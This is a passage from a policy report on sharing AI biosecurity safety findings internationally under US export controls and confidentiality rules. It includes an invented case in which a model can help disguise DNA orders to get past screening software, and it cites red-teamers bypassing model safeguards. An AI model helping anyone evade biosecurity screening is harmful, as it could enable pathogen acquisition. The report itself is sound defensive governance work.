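The developer's agreement matters because a US official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime. CAISI would also need Britain's consent to pass on anything AISI had told it in confidence. The fourth row needs the most caution because the Chinese police might use a name to arrest a critic or an innocent scientist. American officials should first ask whether a warning without the name would be enough.

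Messages from China would need the Chinese government's approval under its rules on important data and state secrets. The government can approve its own warnings, so the law is a smaller obstacle than reluctance to admit a failure to a rival.

Most of what can lawfully be shared is therefore low in detail, but it is still useful. A Chinese developer that learned a type of filter had failed could check its own filters the same day. In the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for the two capitals to form a "habit of talking". Routine exchanges of harmless material, such as test formats, would be one way to form that habit and would also show whether anyone replies.

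### How exchanges fail

Some companies receive warnings but send none, because they benefit from other companies' warnings either way, and sending one takes lawyers' time and exposes a weakness. The American government's automated system for sharing signs of cyberattacks had this problem even though a federal law protected the companies that used it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the amount of information shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. An exchange that depends on one or two members for most of its information can collapse if they stop sending it, even if no one breaks a rule.

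The usual remedy is to give the most information to the members who contribute the most. A strict version of this rule would shut out DNA companies and health ministries, which can stop an attack but may have no findings about models to share. A fairer test is whether a member acts on the information it receives. The exchange could require developers to share findings and DNA companies to report whether they installed a fix and whether it worked.

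One leak can also end the exchange if every member stops sharing information. Microsoft's programme for warning security companies about flaws in its software has survived at least one proven leak. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025 hackers exploited flaws in a Microsoft product at about the time members learned of them, and Microsoft investigated whether someone had leaked the details. It then reportedly stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries such as China, whose laws require them to report flaws to the government. They would get a general written description instead.

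Microsoft could do this because it owned the information and could set the terms alone. An exchange among equals should write the same response into its rules in advance, so that a member suspected of a leak receives less detailed information during the investigation. The other members can then keep sending the warnings that protect people.

Poorer states are most likely to be left out because fewer of them belong to the Australia Group, host an AI developer, or have cleared staff and secure rooms. An outbreak that began in one of them could still spread to other countries, and states that feel cheated may stop cooperating. In 2007, Indonesia refused to share samples of a dangerous bird flu virus with the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a framework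 under which manufacturers that use the shared samples help pay for the system and promise a portion of their vaccines in a pandemic.

Some contact already takes place at a lower level of secrecy. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the *AIxBio Global Forum*, which brings together more than 25 experts and industry figures, including people from institutions in China, India, Jordan and Nigeria. Its working groups study biological design tools and how to evaluate risks. The forum is unofficial and produces public statements, so it does not need licences, but it also has no secret information to share.

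An exchange could do more than this without breaking any export rule. Bare warnings and most safeguard fixes are uncontrolled, so a health ministry in Nairobi could receive them at the same time as one in London. Wealthier members could pay for a secure computer and train two or three people to use it. Before a finding arrives, the exchange could apply for a licence that names those people as recipients of controlled material.

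## A worked case: one finding, five recipients

The following case is invented. On Monday, December 21, 2026, an American developer's safety team finds that its next model can help a customer disguise a DNA order so that one kind of screening software lets it through. The team has written an update that makes the software catch these orders. The developer plans to release the model on Monday, January 11, three weeks later.

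Such a finding is plausible. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think-tank CSIS, describes screening against lists of known dangerous sequences as uneven across the industry and predicts that it will miss AI-generated agents over time.

### The recipients and the four versions

The developer wants to share the finding with five recipients. The first is a British tester who works for the developer in California and has no green card or second citizenship. The second is AISI, which wants to check the finding and test the fix. The third is the EU AI Office, which supervises the developer, a signatory to the EU's code of practice. The fourth is a DNA synthesis company that wrote its own screening software, which has the weakness. The company is in a country outside the Australia Group but not under an American embargo. The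 fifth is a Chinese university laboratory that tests screening software for DNA companies.

There are four versions to choose from, in rising order of detail:

- The bare warning reads: "One common type of DNA order screening can miss disguised orders. Check yours and call us."
- The score is the share of test orders that got through, with the settings of the test.
- The fix is the software update.
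- The transcript records everything the testers asked and the model answered. It includes examples of disguised orders for genetic material from a listed pathogen, which appear in no public source.

Classification, data protection, incident reporting and competition laws do not restrict sharing in this case. The developer tested its own model with its own staff and money, so no official can classify the results. The files contain no customer data, and no personal data once the developer removes its testers' names. Nobody has come to harm, and none of the recipients is a rival AI company. The developer still has to consider export controls, confidentiality, and how much each recipient needs to know.

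### What BIS controls here

The warning and the score contain no instructions for making anything, so they are outside the Export Administration Regulations. The fix is software, which the regulations can cover even when it gives its user no technical knowledge. BIS's *Part 742*, which sets out the licence requirements, covers software for DNA-making machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. A screening update does neither, so it is probably EAR99, the class for unlisted items. The developer must still check who will receive it and how they will use it.

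The transcript is the difficult item. Under Part 742, technology for producing most listed pathogens, or genetic material from them, needs a licence unless it is going to an Australia Group member. For two toxins, BIS requires a licence for every destination, including the United Kingdom. The examples in this transcript concern neither toxin, and a specialist has found nothing in them that looks like military data.

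The developer should also find out who runs and funds the Chinese laboratory before sending it even the warning. The catch-all control in BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies even to an unlisted item like the fix, and the restriction on helping Chinese military intelligence applies even to uncontrolled information like the warning. According to eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, BIS reviews applications to give such help with a presumption of refusal.

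### Twenty answers

A dagger (†) marks an answer on which lawyers could disagree.

| Recipient | Bare warning | Score | Fix | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British tester in California | **Send now.** Not "technology" | **Send now.** Not "technology", and her job already binds her to secrecy | **Send now.** Would need no licence for the UK even if it contained this kind of technology | **Send on conditions.** No licence for the UK if it contains no military data † |
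| UK AI Security Institute | **Send now.** Not "technology" | **Send on conditions.** AISI first accepts a duty of confidence | **Send on conditions.** AISI first accepts a duty of confidence | **Send on conditions.** As for the tester, and AISI follows the US rules on its foreign staff † |
| EU AI Office | **Send now.** Not "technology" | **Send on conditions.** The developer marks its trade secrets, which Article 78 of the AI Act protects | **Do not send.** The office screens no orders | **Do not send.** The office can judge the risk from the score and settings † |
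| Synthesis company outside the Australia Group | **Send now.** Not "technology" | **Send on conditions.** The company first signs a confidentiality agreement | **Send on conditions.** The update must not spell out the disguise † | **Licence first.** The Australia Group exemption does not apply † |
| Laboratory in China | **Send on conditions.** No known link to weapons work or military intelligence | **Do not send.** It reveals an unreleased model's abilities and adds little to the warning | **Send on conditions.** The laboratory is not on the Entity List, and the update does not spell out the disguise † | **Do not send.** It needs a licence, and the laboratory can act without it |

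The answer is "send now" for six of the 20 transfers, "send on conditions" for nine, "licence first" for one and "do not send" for four. The developer can therefore make 15 transfers before release without applying for anything.

Export law would require a licence for only two of the 20, both transcripts. The developer makes the other three refusals by choice, because the recipient could do its job with less. Four of the nine conditions depend on keeping trade secrets confidential, which the parties can settle with a signature or a marking on the file. On these facts, the amount of detail matters more than the recipient's country. All five recipients, including the laboratory in China, can have the warning, but none can have the transcript without at least one check.

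The result depends on the transcript's contents. If the transcript concerned either of the two toxins, or if the State Department's military rules covered it, the developer would need a licence even to share it with the tester and AISI. Three answers would then be "licence first" instead of one.

BIS can also change an answer overnight, as it did for Anthropic in June. CSET explains that BIS can do this orally or in writing. A developer that gets such a call should stop sending at once, without waiting for a letter.

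### Where lawyers could disagree

The most important dispute is over the transcript for the synthesis company, the only recipient for which the developer would seek a licence. The control covers only technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* defines "required" technology as the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS insists on the same test in its guidance on composite materials, which come under the same entry on the control list.

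The developer's lawyer could argue that the examples only show how to get an order past a check, and that getting past a check produces nothing. According to BIS, unpublished information that does not help anyone achieve the controlled characteristics is likely to be EAR99. On that view, the developer could send the transcript to the synthesis company under a confidentiality agreement.

Another lawyer would reply that an order for working genetic material is also an instruction for making it. BIS says the control might apply, for example, to a sensitive biodefence project that must submit its work for review before publication and involves non-standard technology missing from the scientific literature. This transcript is fairly similar. The second argument is safer to act on, because wrongly acting on the first could be an export violation.

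Lawyers could disagree about the fix in a similar way. If its rules describe the disguised orders in enough detail for a reader to reproduce them, the developer may need a licence to send it to the synthesis company or to China. The developer could reduce this doubt by sending a finished program whose rules the user cannot read, although a patient user could still submit test orders to see which ones it blocks.

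The tester and AISI need to know whether any passage counts as military technical data. The specialist thinks none does, but only the State Department can give a formal answer.

The AI Office might object that it cannot check a score without seeing the conversation behind it. The developer would not need an export licence to share that conversation, because Belgium belongs to the Australia Group. The law does not settle how much detail the developer must give the office before release, so the two might compromise by letting the office read the conversation under supervision.

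### Two calendars

The dates below are also invented, except for the time it takes to get a licence, which Bloomfield and colleagues put at a month or more. Because of Christmas and New Year, the developer has 13 working days before release.

| Date | Starting from nothing | With arrangements in place |
|---|---|---|
| December 21 | The team looks for an export lawyer and for someone to call at each recipient | The warning goes to all five recipients, using wording the lawyers approved in advance |
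| December 22 | The lawyer reads the warning | The score goes to AISI, the AI Office and the synthesis company. The fix goes to AISI, the synthesis company and the Chinese laboratory |
| December 23 | The warning goes to everyone except the laboratory | The specialist finishes classifying the transcript, and the tester and AISI receive it |
| December 28 | The specialist starts on the transcript | The synthesis company reports that the fix does not work with its own software. Its engineer receives the examples under an existing licence |
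| December 30 | The tester receives the transcript. The developer applies to BIS for a licence for the synthesis company, and warns the Chinese laboratory after checking it | AISI finds a type of disguised order that the fix still misses, and the developer repairs it |
| January 6 | AISI and the synthesis company sign confidentiality agreements and receive the score and the fix | The synthesis company installs a version that works |
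| January 8 | The synthesis company reports that the fix does not work with its own software | The developer checks that every recipient has the repaired version it needs |
| January 11 | Planned release, with the synthesis company still exposed | Planned release |
| End of January or later | BIS decides on the licence | No licence is pending |

In the unprepared calendar, the warning reaches most recipients only two days late, but the fix arrives 15 days late. On January 8, one working day before the release, the synthesis company discovers that the fix fails on its system. AISI has too little time to find the type of disguised order that the fix still misses. The company then needs the transcript, the only item for which it has to wait for BIS.

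An unprepared developer still has some choices. It can send the bare warning on the first day, if someone will approve two short sentences without a meeting. It can postpone the release, which costs money but needs nobody's permission. It can also add a filter so that the model refuses to help with disguised orders. The filter is worth adding, but it is a poor substitute for repairing the screening. Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers got past models' safety defences more than 70% of the time.

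Several of the arrangements in the right-hand column take little effort. The developer can keep a list of contacts, an approved warning and signed confidentiality agreements before it knows what it will find. It can also keep a specialist on call, because deciding whether information is controlled usually takes an expert hours of work, according to Just Security.

The advance licence is much harder to get, because the developer has to describe technology that does not exist yet. The developer might ask for permission to give two named engineers any technology on listed genetic material that comes up in screening tests. BIS considers whether the stated use makes sense, whether the recipient can store the material securely, whether someone might divert it to weapons work, and how well the recipient's country controls exports. The synthesis company can prepare evidence on most of these points.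 BIS might still find the request too open-ended and limit the licence to particular organisms, in which case the left-hand column would apply again to a finding about any other organism.

The two columns are also equally exposed to changes in the rules. In this case the release date falls a day after the last day of BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule. That rule covers organisations at least half owned by those on the Entity List, and BIS has extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Stakes held by different listed owners are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% reach the threshold, an example given in National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*.

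Suppose listed organisations own half of the Chinese laboratory. The developer could send it the fix on January 8 without a licence, but might need one to send a small correction on January 12. In December, the developer should check who owns the laboratory, and on January 11 it should check whether BIS has extended the suspension again.

### Signs that the process is failing

A manager who never sees a transcript can still notice signs of trouble, such as a test team that changes after the lawyers have reviewed it. Nothing in the British tester's row of the table needs a licence, so if the developer takes her off the project, someone has applied the wrong rule or has not looked it up. The manager should ask for the rule behind each such change in writing, and should not accept "to be safe" as an answer.

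Another sign is a legal team that insists on a licence before every transfer. In this case, that would delay 15 transfers that don't need one. The unnecessary applications would also give BIS more work and lengthen the wait for the one transfer that does need a licence.

Foreign partners may also stop making requests. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models in June because it could not sort users by nationality, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. An institute that expects to lose access halfway through a test might prefer to test a model nobody can switch off. A developer whose partners made fewer requests for this reason might mistake the drop for efficiency.

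Review can easily produce reports that nobody can act on, because any reviewer can remove a sentence and nobody has to restore it. A DNA company that reads the warning in this case will know to check its screening and whom to call. Removing the words "DNA order screening" would make the warning even safer to send, but useless. A month after each warning, the developer should ask the recipients what they changed. If several warnings in a row have changed nothing, they are probably too vague or going to the wrong people.

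Missing records are harder to spot, since a conversation leaves no file. The tester's manager might explain the examples to her at a whiteboard without thinking of it as an export. Crowell & Moring point out that the duty to keep export records continues while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The developer can test its log by asking one person at AISI and one at the synthesis company to list everything they have received, and comparing their lists with the log. If the synthesis company's engineer has a passage that is missing from the log, the developer cannot tell whether the licence covered it or who else has a copy.
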